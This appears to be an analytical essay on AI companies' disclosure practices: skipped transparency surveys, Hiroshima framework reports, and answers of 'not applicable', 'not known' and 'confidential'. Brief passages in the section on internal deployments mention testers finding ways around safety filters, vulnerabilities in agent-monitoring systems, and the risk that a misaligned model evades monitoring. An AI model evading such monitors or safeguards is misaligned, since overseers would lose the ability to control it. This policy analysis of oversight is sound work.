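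Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to report. (Wan and colleagues count ten such companies but name only these nine.) One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason, but "not an AI developer" is hard to accept at face value because the team had looked for companies with prominent foundation models. The company that gave this reason may build models only for its own products and think of itself as a software or hardware firm.

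The claim about business customers fits badly with the results, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM's 95 out of 100 is the highest score in the index's history. A company might still prefer to give such information to its customers privately, under contract, in which case its refusal shows only that it doesn't want to tell the public.

Being too busy is a fair excuse for a start-up. Developers had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to gather facts from several teams and clear them for release. That is much more work than filling in the Hiroshima form, for which the OECD allows three to four hours. For a company the size of Microsoft or Apple, being too busy would be a weak excuse, because it would mean only that the index was a low priority.

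None of these reasons is about a particular practice, as one would expect if companies decide about the questionnaire as a whole. But a company embarrassed by its answers would probably not say so.

Wan and colleagues scored six companies that had sent no report but that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other nonparticipants got no score. As a result, xAI shares last place with 14 points, while Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, which also sent nothing, don't appear in the ranking. A reader who looks only at the ranking won't see that they declined. Scoring some nonparticipants also makes the averages harder to compare over time. The 2024 average was much higher than the 2025 one partly because it covered only companies that volunteered.

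### Pledges to the Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima framework offers a different test, because many companies publicly promised to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that made this commitment for the first round, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SoftBank. All 13 did report, according to the OECD's public list. Twelve of the reports are dated no later than about a week after the deadline of 15 April 2025. Amazon's is dated 31 October, so it would have been wrong to conclude that summer that Amazon had refused to report.

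The pledges for version 2.0 have produced much less so far. In May 2026 the OECD published the names of more than 50 organisations that had promised to report, and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September. Based on a comparison of the two lists, only 20 of 55 pledgers (36%) were among them. (Google seems to be on both lists, which would make it 21 of 56.) Another four reports appeared in November, none from a pledger. Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral, SoftBank and Zalando are among the pledgers that hadn't reported by the end of that month.

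Ten of the 31 reports came from organisations that weren't on the pledge list, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. Whether an organisation had pledged was therefore a poor guide to whether it would report.

The 13 companies in the first round were mostly large technology firms with lawyers and policy staff, while many on the 2026 list are small French AI companies that signed up around a launch event in Paris. Pledging takes little effort, but the report is due months later, when a small firm may have other priorities. The OECD has moved the date for inclusion in its next analysis to 15 January 2027, so the other pledgers still have time. Given what happened with Amazon, some of them will probably report. For now, a missing report from a pledger shows only that reporting isn't urgent to it.

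#### Who comes back and who joins

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by the end of November 2026. The nine that hadn't were ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a research and education service. All nine had passed the 12-month limit, so the OECD could take them off its list of participants. TELUS Digital's absence, at least, looks harmless, because it belongs to the Canadian telecoms group TELUS, which did report again, and it had found much of the first form inapplicable.

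Which companies join seems to depend a lot on where the organisers are. In 2025, nine of the 25 reports came from Japan, whose government had started the Hiroshima process, and none came from France. Of the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, nine came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. The French companies probably joined because someone asked them to, since it's unlikely that they all became more careful about AI within a year.

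Company size also affects who reports. Of the first 24 organisations to report, Bogen and colleagues classify 18 as large (at least 250 employees). Three had between 50 and 249 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Small companies are short of staff and may also lack the policy knowledge to complete the form. Some specialised firms thought the form was meant for developers of foundation models. The OECD (2026) designed version 2.0 partly to make reporting easier for smaller firms.

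Some companies may not know about the framework. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in and around the AI field, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among AI companies in general is probably lower.

Ignorance can't explain every missing report, however. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had reported. Those organisations knew the form and how to fill it in. Unless several of them had no AI systems to report on, they must have seen too little benefit in reporting, or some risk in it. Bogen and colleagues think the incentives are weak, and suggest that governments and large buyers could favour companies with good reports when they award contracts or funding.

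### The same companies in different schemes

If nonparticipation were a sign of general secrecy, the same companies would be missing everywhere. For the most part, they aren't:

| Company | Transparency Index report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 (to 30 November) | AI Safety Index survey, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | No | Not asked |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
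| Cohere | Declined | No | Yes | Not asked |
| IBM | Yes | No | No | Not asked |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Declined | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
| Mistral | No | No | Pledged, no report yet | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No reply | Not eligible | Not eligible | Yes |

IBM has the highest Transparency Index score on record but has never filed a Hiroshima report. Microsoft declined to take part in the index but has reported to the OECD twice. Zhipu AI didn't answer the Transparency Index team's messages in 2025, but a year later, under its new name, it completed the AI Safety Index survey. A regulator who looked at only one scheme could have concluded that any of these companies was secretive.

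Only Mistral and xAI are missing from every column. Repeated absence is better evidence of unwillingness than a single refusal, because a busy month or a dislike of one organiser can't easily explain every absence. However, Mistral has pledged to report under the Hiroshima framework, and xAI answered the survey for the previous edition of the AI Safety Index.

A company may also distrust a particular organiser. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral didn't give this as its reason for ignoring the survey, but a company that thinks the graders are biased against it has little reason to help them. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, which could add to the distrust.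 The same company might well answer a questionnaire from an intergovernmental body.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in the survey. Participation in the AI Safety Index therefore seems to have grown while participation in the Transparency Index halved, so it is hard to speak of one industry-wide trend.

### Why companies that don't respond get low scores

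The Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the five respondents' overall scores averaged 1.83 and the other four companies' averaged 0.58. Every respondent scored higher than every non-respondent, though Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.88 to 0.87.

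If responding to the survey were unrelated to the scores, chance would produce such a perfect split only once in 126 times. But a company's score could be low because it didn't respond, since the graders rely partly on survey answers and may also give credit for the reply itself. The split alone therefore doesn't show that careless companies avoid surveys.

Replying to the survey earns credit. "Survey engagement" is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing category, one of six categories that the institute averages into the overall score. Reviewers choose their own weights within a category. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, the reply would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points at most. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but much less than the 1.25 points between the two groups.

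Four other indicators in the same category also concern joining something voluntary, including Hiroshima reporting, for which Chinese developers aren't eligible. If the indicators are weighted equally, the five together could be worth up to 0.36 points.

The evidence a company supplies in its reply can affect its rating. Institute staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 and gave 0 wherever they had no information. Google averaged 5.6, close to Anthropic's 5.7, and the only source listed for Google's rating is its survey reply. Without that reply, Google might have received close to 0 for the same policy, although its public code of conduct could have earned it a little. xAI's rating of 1.0 is based on its 2025 survey reply. Z.ai, however, replied and still got 0.

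The survey evidence can't be the main cause of the overall gap between respondents and nonrespondents, because the gap is almost as wide in a category that hardly depends on the survey. The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. The "current harms" category relies mainly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run, and on published incidents and policies. When letter grades are converted to numbers, respondents average about 1.8 in this category and nonrespondents about 0.6. xAI's F, for example, is due in good part to reports that people used its Grok model to make sexualized images of real people, including minors.

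Companies that answer the survey seem to perform better, at least among these nine. But this doesn't show that companies that don't reply are careless. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have plenty of money and large policy teams, which could help them both manage risks and answer surveys. The two groups' grades also overlap on current harms, where Meta got the same grade as DeepSeek, and Z.ai got the same grade as Alibaba.

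A careful company may choose not to report because a candid answer can count against it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models, and it said that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. Companies that did not disclose the timing avoided that criticism, whether or not their practices are better.

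#### The same test on the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index shows a similar gap. Across its main dimensions, the seven companies that sent reports average about 55%, and the six that didn't average about 28%. Here too, individual companies break the pattern. Anthropic sent no report and averages 52%, ahead of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all sent one.

Two figures from Wan and colleagues give some idea of how much of this 27-point gap comes from taking part. In 2025 the team sent every company a draft of its scores, and the companies' corrections and additions raised scores by 9.71 points on average. In 2024, when every company in the index had submitted a report, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. These figures suggest that participation itself could explain very roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The estimate is crude because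 the six companies without reports could also respond to their drafts, and the indicators changed between the two years.

For the six companies without reports, staff and an AI agent searched separately for public information. The agent found relevant material that the staff had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the staff found material that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Since two thorough searches each missed so much, both probably missed some information that a company could have pointed to in its own report.

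A transparency index is right to give a company points for reporting, because the company has made something public. Those points are much weaker evidence of what the company does. In 2024 several companies explained in their reports for the first time that they employed no human workers to create training data, so it would have been wrong to read their earlier silence as a sign of poor working conditions.

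Both teams could directly measure how many points a company loses by not taking part when its practices stay the same. The Future of Life Institute could ask its reviewers to grade all nine companies on public evidence alone, and then again with the survey replies. Wan and colleagues could compile reports on their seven volunteers from public sources, as if those companies had refused, and compare the scores with the published ones.

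### Counting companies that never answered

The largest collection of corporate AI disclosures has this problem on a much bigger scale. It was compiled by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says it covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and combines public disclosures with survey replies, so a company could apparently be counted without answering any survey questions.

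UNESCO and the foundation found that 72% of the companies do not report carrying out any AI-related impact assessment. Some of these companies may have carried one out without publishing anything about it, so the 72% can't be read as the share that don't assess the impact of their AI. If every company that reports an assessment is telling the truth, the share that carry one out could be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

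Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about how often companies disclose their assessments. If 90% of the companies that carry out assessments disclose them, the true share of companies doing assessments is about 31%. If only half disclose them, it is 56%. The lower disclosure rate may be more realistic for many companies outside the technology industry, since few people expect a supermarket or an insurer to publish its internal reviews of AI tools.

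Digital Watch describes a report that makes a similar inference about employment from what companies disclose to what they do. The report finds that companies don't adequately protect workers as AI changes their jobs. Part of its evidence is that 31% of companies claim to have an AI training programme and 12% offer structured training with comprehensive coverage. Some companies will have trained their staff without announcing it, so these figures are good evidence that companies publish little about training but weaker evidence that they provide little.

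Separate figures for companies that answered the survey and companies that didn't would help. Companies that answered could say "no", which is much stronger evidence than the absence of a statement on a website. They are probably also more careful than average, since companies with something to show are more likely to reply. Their rate of impact assessments would then be a reasonable upper estimate for all 2,972 companies, and 28% would be the lower estimate.

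## Answers of "not applicable", "not known" and "confidential"

A company that answers "not applicable", "not known" or "confidential" gives a reason for the particular gap, unlike one that ignores the questionnaire. Outsiders can check that reason because it is a claim about the company. "Not applicable" means that the question doesn't fit the company, "not known" that nobody there has the information, and "confidential" that the company has the information and publishing it would do harm. Even a poor reason limits what the company can say later. If it calls a test result confidential this year, it can't easily explain next year that it never ran the test.

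The organiser's form affects which reason a company gives. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form has 31 numbered questions, and 13 of them let companies choose between "no" and "not applicable". The OECD offers no box for "not known" or "confidential", so a company with either reason has to write it in a text field or tick a box that doesn't quite fit. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use for their sustainability reports, accepts omissions only for reasons on a fixed list. A list makes the reasons easy to count, but a regulator still has to check whether they are true.

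### Not applicable

Many questions apply only if a company meets some condition. "How do you protect your model weights?", for example, applies only if the company has model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that answers "not applicable" claims that it doesn't meet the condition. To check the claim, a reader has to identify the condition and compare it with the company's products and role.

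Some questions apply to every company and can be answered "yes" or "no". Version 2.0 asks whether a company develops or deploys AI agents, and whether it shares research and good practice on managing risk. Both questions still have a "not applicable" box next to the "no" box. A regulator can read "not applicable" there as "no" unless the company explains its answer.

In its May 2025 report, TELUS Digital marked six of the 39 questions "not applicable": three of the five on transparency, one on AI incidents and both of those on labelling AI-generated content. For the incident and labelling questions, it explained that it "does not deploy Advanced AI systems". Bogen and colleagues repeated this explanation in their study, but it doesn't fit the company's products. TELUS International (2024), as the company was then called, had announced Fuel iX, a platform that gives businesses access to more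 than 100 large language models. TELUS Digital has also reported that its staff built more than 21,000 AI assistants on the platform.

Whether Fuel iX counts depends on the word "advanced". According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD applies the word to any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A platform that runs on large language models qualifies. TELUS Digital may have thought that "advanced" meant only the most powerful models, or only models it had built itself. That would be an understandable mistake, since the G7 wrote the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

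The six answers also differ a lot in quality. The answer about the sources of training data comes closest to being right, because Fuel iX runs on other companies' models. But that question also covers data annotation (labelling examples for AI systems to learn from), and TELUS Digital runs an annotation business. The company wrote "not applicable" on privacy policies, although it linked to its customer privacy policy under another question. It also wrote "not applicable" on labelling, but then added that it labels Fuel iX as an AI system, so the real answer seems to be yes.

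TELUS Digital's answer about AI incidents leaves a gap, because a company that runs language models for business customers can have such incidents. TELUS Digital describes in detail how it records security breaches and tells clients about them, but a reader can't tell whether the same process would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A regulator with time for only one follow-up question should ask about this case.

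I don't think the company was using "not applicable" as a polite form of "no".

One company answered "Not at the moment" to two questions about supporting the UN's development goals and plainly admitted that it has no specific policies on data quality. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, had trouble with questions meant for developers, so it described how it advises its clients instead. Such an answer is harder to count than "not applicable", but it tells readers more.

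Version 2.0 should prevent some of these mix-ups, because the OECD now recommends the training-data question only for model developers. This leaves a gap, because companies choose their own role on the form. TELUS Digital, for example, lists fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) among its services. A firm that does this could call itself a model developer or an application developer, and if it ticks only "application developer" it can skip the training-data question. A regulator can compare the chosen role with what the company sells.

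Other regimes also let companies decide which requirements apply to them. Under the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, a company decides which topics are material, meaning important enough to report on, and can leave out others. Under New York City's law on audits of hiring software, employers decide whether the law covers them. In such cases readers need the company's reasoning as well as its decision.

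A company can also state exactly what it excludes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle outsiders' reports of security flaws. Only 46 vendors (17%) stated which AI problems they accept reports about. Another 115 didn't mention AI, and the remaining 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. Since 96 vendors had no channel, only about seven can have had a policy of rejecting AI reports.

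Vendors that list AI problems often exclude jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. That may be a bad policy, but researchers know jailbreaks are excluded, and critics can object to a definite rule. 115 vendors don't mention AI problems, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak in one of their products has to send a report to find out whether the vendor will accept it.

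### Not known

A company may answer "not known" because it never collected the information or because another company holds it. Without an explanation, readers can't tell which is true, and the two cases call for different follow-ups.

For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues introduced a rule that gives a developer the point if it discloses that it doesn't have the information and names the party it depends on for it. Their example is a developer that trains its model on a rented cloud service and needs the cloud company's help to report energy use. They also generally give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about the contract. A developer that never measured something and has no supplier to name doesn't qualify.

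In the model in which only some companies hold the information, a company with bad results can leave an answer blank and look the same as one with no results. The rule fixes this because a regulator can ask the supplier a developer names whether the developer's account is true.

Readers of the index can easily misunderstand its scores. Writer scored 100% on the questions about usage data and IBM scored 80%, against an average of 25%, yet both disclose that they lack key information about how their business customers use their models. Since no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, Writer presumably earned some of its points by admitting what it doesn't have. That is fair in an index of transparency, but readers still don't learn how people use these models.

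A regulator can sometimes know in advance that a developer can't blame a cloud company for missing figures. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google and xAI all disclose that they train on computers they own, yet none discloses any of the key information about environmental impact. They could still say that they never measured energy use, but not measuring it would be their own decision. Renting computers may not be much of an obstacle to disclosure either, since Wan and colleagues list Writer, which uses outside cloud companies, as one of only two developers that disclose energy and water use for the final training run.

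A developer that would rather not publish a figure could get around the rule by agreeing to a contract clause that forbids publication, or by not asking its supplier for the figure. A regulator can check for the second by asking when the developer last requested the information and what the supplier replied. A developer that answers "not known" two years running and has never asked is choosing not to find out.

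The Hiroshima form has a near equivalent. On several security questions, companies can tick a box saying they have delegated the responsibilities by contract to model or infrastructure providers. They don't have to name the provider, so a reader can't follow up without asking the company first.

In a large company, "not known" may mean only that one department doesn't know. Bogen and colleagues found that the relevant information is often held by clients, partners or parts of the organisation that have little contact with each other. Some respondents seem to guess instead of saying they don't know. TELUS Digital wrote that its security policies "likely serve as a repository of best practices", and that its ethics surveys show a focus that "likely extends to AI development". Because a company shouldn't have to guess about its own practices, a careful reader would count these answers as "not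 known".

### Confidential

When a company answers "confidential", a regulator needs to check whether disclosing each piece of information the company left out would do harm.

Companies have good reason to be overcautious. The OECD makes each organisation responsible for anything it discloses, even by accident, and doesn't redact reports before publishing them. An employee can get the company into trouble by revealing too much, but probably not by withholding too much. TELUS Digital handled confidentiality fairly well when the form asked whether it tells the public about its risk policies. It linked to its public privacy policy and explained that it keeps its detailed security and risk policies confidential, so readers know roughly what it will and won't disclose.

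Readers can test a claim of confidentiality by checking whether competitors disclose the same thing. The Transparency Index awards a point to developers that disclose enough about the security measures they use to prevent theft of their model weights. Critics worry that publishing such measures helps thieves, but eight of the 13 developers earned the point, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A developer that calls even a general description confidential therefore has a weak case, though it could have good reason to withhold the details of how its access controls work.

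The same test applies to the company that told the Future of Life Institute that the names, missions and sizes of its safety teams were confidential. AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclose how they organise the staff who build and release their flagship models, so this kind of information isn't always too sensitive to publish. Competitors might learn something useful from the sizes of the safety teams, but it is harder to see how disclosing their missions could do harm, and the company gave the same answer for both.

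#### Who can see the information

A company can keep information from the public and still show it to outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator could leak ways around a safeguard or carry knowledge from one developer to another. They think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

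A regulator can respond to "confidential" by asking who outside the company has seen the information. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form partly covers this, because its options for how companies share the results of risk evaluations include protected information sharing and reporting to regulators. If a company ticks one of these, the recipient could confirm the claim.

#### Rules for redaction

California's SB 53 is stricter about confidential information. As Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. Developers can redact the published text, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version. The description tells readers what kind of information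 is missing. Keeping the full version matters more, because an investigator could later check the justification against it. A company that writes "confidential" on the Hiroshima form may have no fuller version to check.

Two developers have recently agreed on redaction rules with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request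 delays.

A redaction in an evaluator's report is better evidence than a company's own "confidential", because somebody outside the company has read the missing text. It would be even better if the evaluator could say whether that text changes the conclusions. Otherwise, readers have to trust that the evaluator would object to an unreasonable redaction, even though it may want the company to give it access again. Delays are harder to notice than redactions, because outsiders can't tell that a report is three months late unless the evaluator publishes the date it finished.

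### Safeguards and internal deployments

An answer of "confidential" is hardest to judge when it concerns developers' internal use of their most capable models to write code, run research or produce training data for the next model. Customers and academics can test a released model, but they can't observe these uses. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue that developers should disclose more about internal use, including how much the models do without supervision and how the company monitors them.

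Their best evidence that disclosure improves safety comes from cases in which outsiders found something. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and US unreleased versions of their safety filters, and the testers found ways around them that the companies then used to strengthen the filters. In both cases, though, the developers showed their systems to a few trusted experts, so the examples support private access but are little evidence that publishing the same information would help.

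There are several arguments against publishing. A description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or even a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) to evade it. Competitors could learn about a developer's strategy from the share of its computing power that goes to internal work, and might speed up their own research in response. Companies might examine themselves less closely if they expected to publish what they found.

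Charnock, Moreno and colleagues answer most of these objections by proposing summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted evaluators. They also separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing a company's general method for training a model to be honest rarely gives an attacker anything to exploit, but publishing how a filter works might. So "confidential" is a more plausible answer about filters than about training methods.

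They concede that private reporting doesn't help a developer whose real worry is embarrassment. A private report would hide weak safeguards from the public but not from the regulator, whom the developer may fear most. Regulators can therefore test a claim of confidentiality by offering to receive the information privately. A developer with a real secret should be willing to share it under suitable protection, so confidentiality alone doesn't adequately explain refusing every private arrangement.

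The paper is less convincing on honesty. It argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because their published frameworks form a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. But someone first has to discover that the claim is false, which is difficult when the models are used only inside the company. The paper acknowledges this and points to a later assessment in which four large developers, including Anthropic, let METR examine the strongest models they use internally.

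### One question, seven answers

Suppose a regulator asks 200 developers, all of which use their own models internally, whether they have tested if a model can get past their monitoring. Half have run such a test and half haven't, so the probability that any one of them hasn't is 50% before it answers. The figures in this table are invented:

| Answer | Out of 100 developers that ran no test | Out of 100 that ran one | Probability that the developer ran no test |
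|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| "Not applicable" | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| "Not known" | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| "Confidential" | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| "Confidential", with the date of the test and the name of an outside evaluator that has seen the results | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| "No" | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| A description of the test | 4 | 41 | 9% |

"Not applicable" is more concerning than a blank here because the question applies to all 200 developers. The four that ran a test but gave this answer must have misread the question. "Not known" is a strange answer from a developer about its own testing, but the person filling in the form may not have asked the right team.

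"Confidential" is the only reason that, given without explanation, makes it more likely that a developer ran a test, since developers that ran one have results to protect. How much more likely depends on how many developers without a test bluff. If 40 of them wrote "confidential" instead of 15, the answer would instead raise the probability of no test to 67%. A rule that requires companies to keep the full text, like California's, should discourage bluffing, because an investigator could ask to see it.

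Naming an evaluator makes the biggest difference, because the regulator can check the claim with one email. Detail also helps when companies give other reasons. If a company truthfully writes, "Not applicable: we train no models, and our staff use only a supplier's chatbot," it doesn't belong among the 200. If another writes that its supplier runs the monitoring and hasn't replied to a request for the test results, the regulator knows whom to ask.

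Detail can also show that a reason is wrong. A developer that writes "not applicable, because only our researchers use the model" confirms that the question applies to it, much as TELUS Digital did when it mentioned Fuel iX.

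## Generic answers and how to measure them

When a developer answers "confidential", a regulator can test that claim. A generic answer such as "we take a comprehensive approach to safety" fills the box and passes the OECD's checks, but it claims almost nothing, so a critic has nothing to disprove.

To judge whether an answer is boilerplate, a regulator needs to know whether a company without the practice could truthfully publish the same words. The usual test is only whether another company could publish the text unchanged. Thousands of companies could publish "all our staff log in with two-factor authentication", but the sentence is still informative because a company without two-factor authentication would be lying if it published it. Companies with good security and companies with hardly any can both honestly publish "we take login security seriously". Both kinds of company will probably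 do so about equally often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the regulator learns almost nothing from the sentence.

Software can't answer that question directly, so researchers who study company reports have measured things that tend to go with boilerplate, such as wording that many companies share or a lack of names and numbers.

### Measures based on word counts

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, measured shared wording in the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies from 42 countries outside the US. They used software to find four-word phrases that appear in 60% to 80% of the reports from the same country. They excluded more common phrases because these are mostly harmless, such as "as a result of", or required by regulators. A report's boilerplate score is the share of its words that are in sentences containing at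 least one of the remaining phrases. The average score was 7%.

Under the same thresholds, a phrase in the 31 Hiroshima reports filed under version 2.0 would count if it appeared in 19 to 24 of them. Many such phrases would repeat the wording of the questions, so a researcher would have to delete that wording first. The method also misses companies that make the same empty statement in different words, and it would discard boilerplate that nearly every company uses along with the harmless phrases.

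A company can also recycle its own text. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, compared the section of US annual reports in which managers discuss results with the same section a year earlier. They used cosine similarity, which starts from a count of how often each word appears in each text:

similarity = sum of (count in text A × count in text B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

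A text's "length" here is the square root of the sum of its squared word counts. Similarity ranges from 0, for two texts with no words in common, to 1, for two texts with the same words in the same proportions. Suppose a developer wrote "outside experts test every model before release" last year and "outside experts test one model before release" this year. Each sentence has seven different words, and they share six, so the similarity is 6 ÷ (√7 × √7), or about 0.86.

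The software scores the two sentences as similar, even though the developer has drastically cut its outside testing. Brown and Tucker gave less weight to very common words, which would push the score even closer to 1 here, because "every" and "one" are common. They also adjusted for length, since long documents tend to look alike just because they contain more words. A high score shows that a company has barely edited its text. That is a fair criticism if its products have changed a lot, but if its policy is the same as last year, repeating the text is honest.

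Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific companies are when they describe their main risks in US annual reports. Their software counts names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the total by the number of words. One of their examples is a nine-word sentence saying that a company's China business relies heavily on Microsoft for supply. It contains two names, China and Microsoft. A version saying that one of the company's geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier would score zero. Hope and colleagues also asked accounting students to grade a random sample of disclosures by hand, and the students' scores correlated highly with the software's.

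This measure can easily mislead when applied to safety reports. It would give a high score to a sentence about the chief executive's speech at a Paris conference in March, but zero to a far more useful sentence explaining that testers got dangerous instructions by pretending to be a chemistry teacher.

Stock market evidence suggests that these measures capture something readers value. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that companies with less boilerplate had more easily traded shares, more analysts following them and more institutional owners. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more when a company filed a more specific report, and that analysts judged a company's risk reliably only when its disclosures were relatively specific. But neither study tested whether companies with less generic reports managed risk better, and investors can find a report useful even if the company is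 no better at managing risk.

### The AI Risk Observatory

With a language model, researchers can apply the definition of boilerplate more directly, by describing it in a prompt and asking for a grade. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did this for 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK, published from 2020 to early 2026. Software first picked out passages that contain AI terms, along with the two paragraphs on either side. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each of the 24,189 passages by type, such as a description of how the company uses AI or of a risk that AI creates. It also graded how much the company disclosed in each passage about use, risk or suppliers. For risks, the three grades were:

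- *Boilerplate*: the passage could appear unchanged in any company's report. An example is a statement that AI poses risks that the company continues to monitor.
- *Moderate*: the company names a particular kind of risk but gives no concrete response, as when it writes that AI regulation may affect its compliance obligations.
- *Substantive*: the company describes how the risk arises and at least one concrete response. An example is a bank that worries about unreliable credit decisions and has a person review every AI decision above £50,000.

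In 2020, 2.8% of reports mentioned AI as a risk. By 2025, 41.2% did (643 of 1,561). Only 67 of those 643 were graded substantive, or 4.3% of all reports that year. About 505 of the 643 (78.5%) were graded moderate and about 71 (11%) were graded boilerplate.

Jaworski and Sutton conclude that AI disclosure is rarely pure boilerplate, but that conclusion depends heavily on how they separated boilerplate from moderate disclosure. One of the moderate examples in their prompt is a company that faces growing cybersecurity risks from AI-enabled attacks. Almost any company with a computer network could publish that sentence, whether or not it had done anything about the attacks. A regulator interested in practices might count most of the moderate group as boilerplate, which would put the boilerplate share somewhere between 11% and 90%. The 10.4% figure for substantive reports is more useful, because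 a company has to describe something it has done or committed to do to earn that grade.

The 4.3% figure leaves out some reports with at least one substantive passage, because each report gets the most common grade among its risk passages, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with three moderate passages and two substantive ones counts as moderate, although it contains the detail a regulator wants. A company may also name a risk in one chapter and describe its controls in another. The model would then grade the two passages separately and might find neither substantive.

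#### How reliable the labels are

To validate the method, a person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages about AI risk (recall 0.97) and wrongly flagged about 20 others (precision 0.82). It was much less reliable at sorting risks into ten categories such as cybersecurity or workforce impacts. On average, the model's categories matched the person's for about a third of the categories that either had chosen (an overlap of 0.33). Jaworski and Sutton think much of this gap arose because the model assigned more categories, often valid ones.

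A single human annotator reviewed every disagreement with the model and chose the answer that seemed right. This probably makes the model look better than it would against an independent second reader, because the model's answer could sway the annotator, who also had no reason to revisit passages where both gave the same wrong answer. All the passages came from reports that large companies published in 2023 and 2024, so they give little evidence of how well the method works on smaller companies' reports.

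For measuring vague answers, the study's biggest weakness is that its validation figures cover the labels but not the three grades. Jaworski and Sutton call the line between moderate and substantive inherently subjective. To check whether the 10.4% is roughly right, two or three people could grade a few hundred passages without seeing the model's answers. Jaworski and Sutton have published their prompts and the classified passages, so another team could do this with little effort.

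The trend is more reliable than the level, because if the model graded a little too strictly, it presumably did so every year. Since 2023, the number of reports that mention AI risk has more than tripled, while the share of them that are substantive has stayed near 10%.

### AI risk in US filings

American companies mention AI risk at about the same rate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies must send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI there but not in the description of their business.

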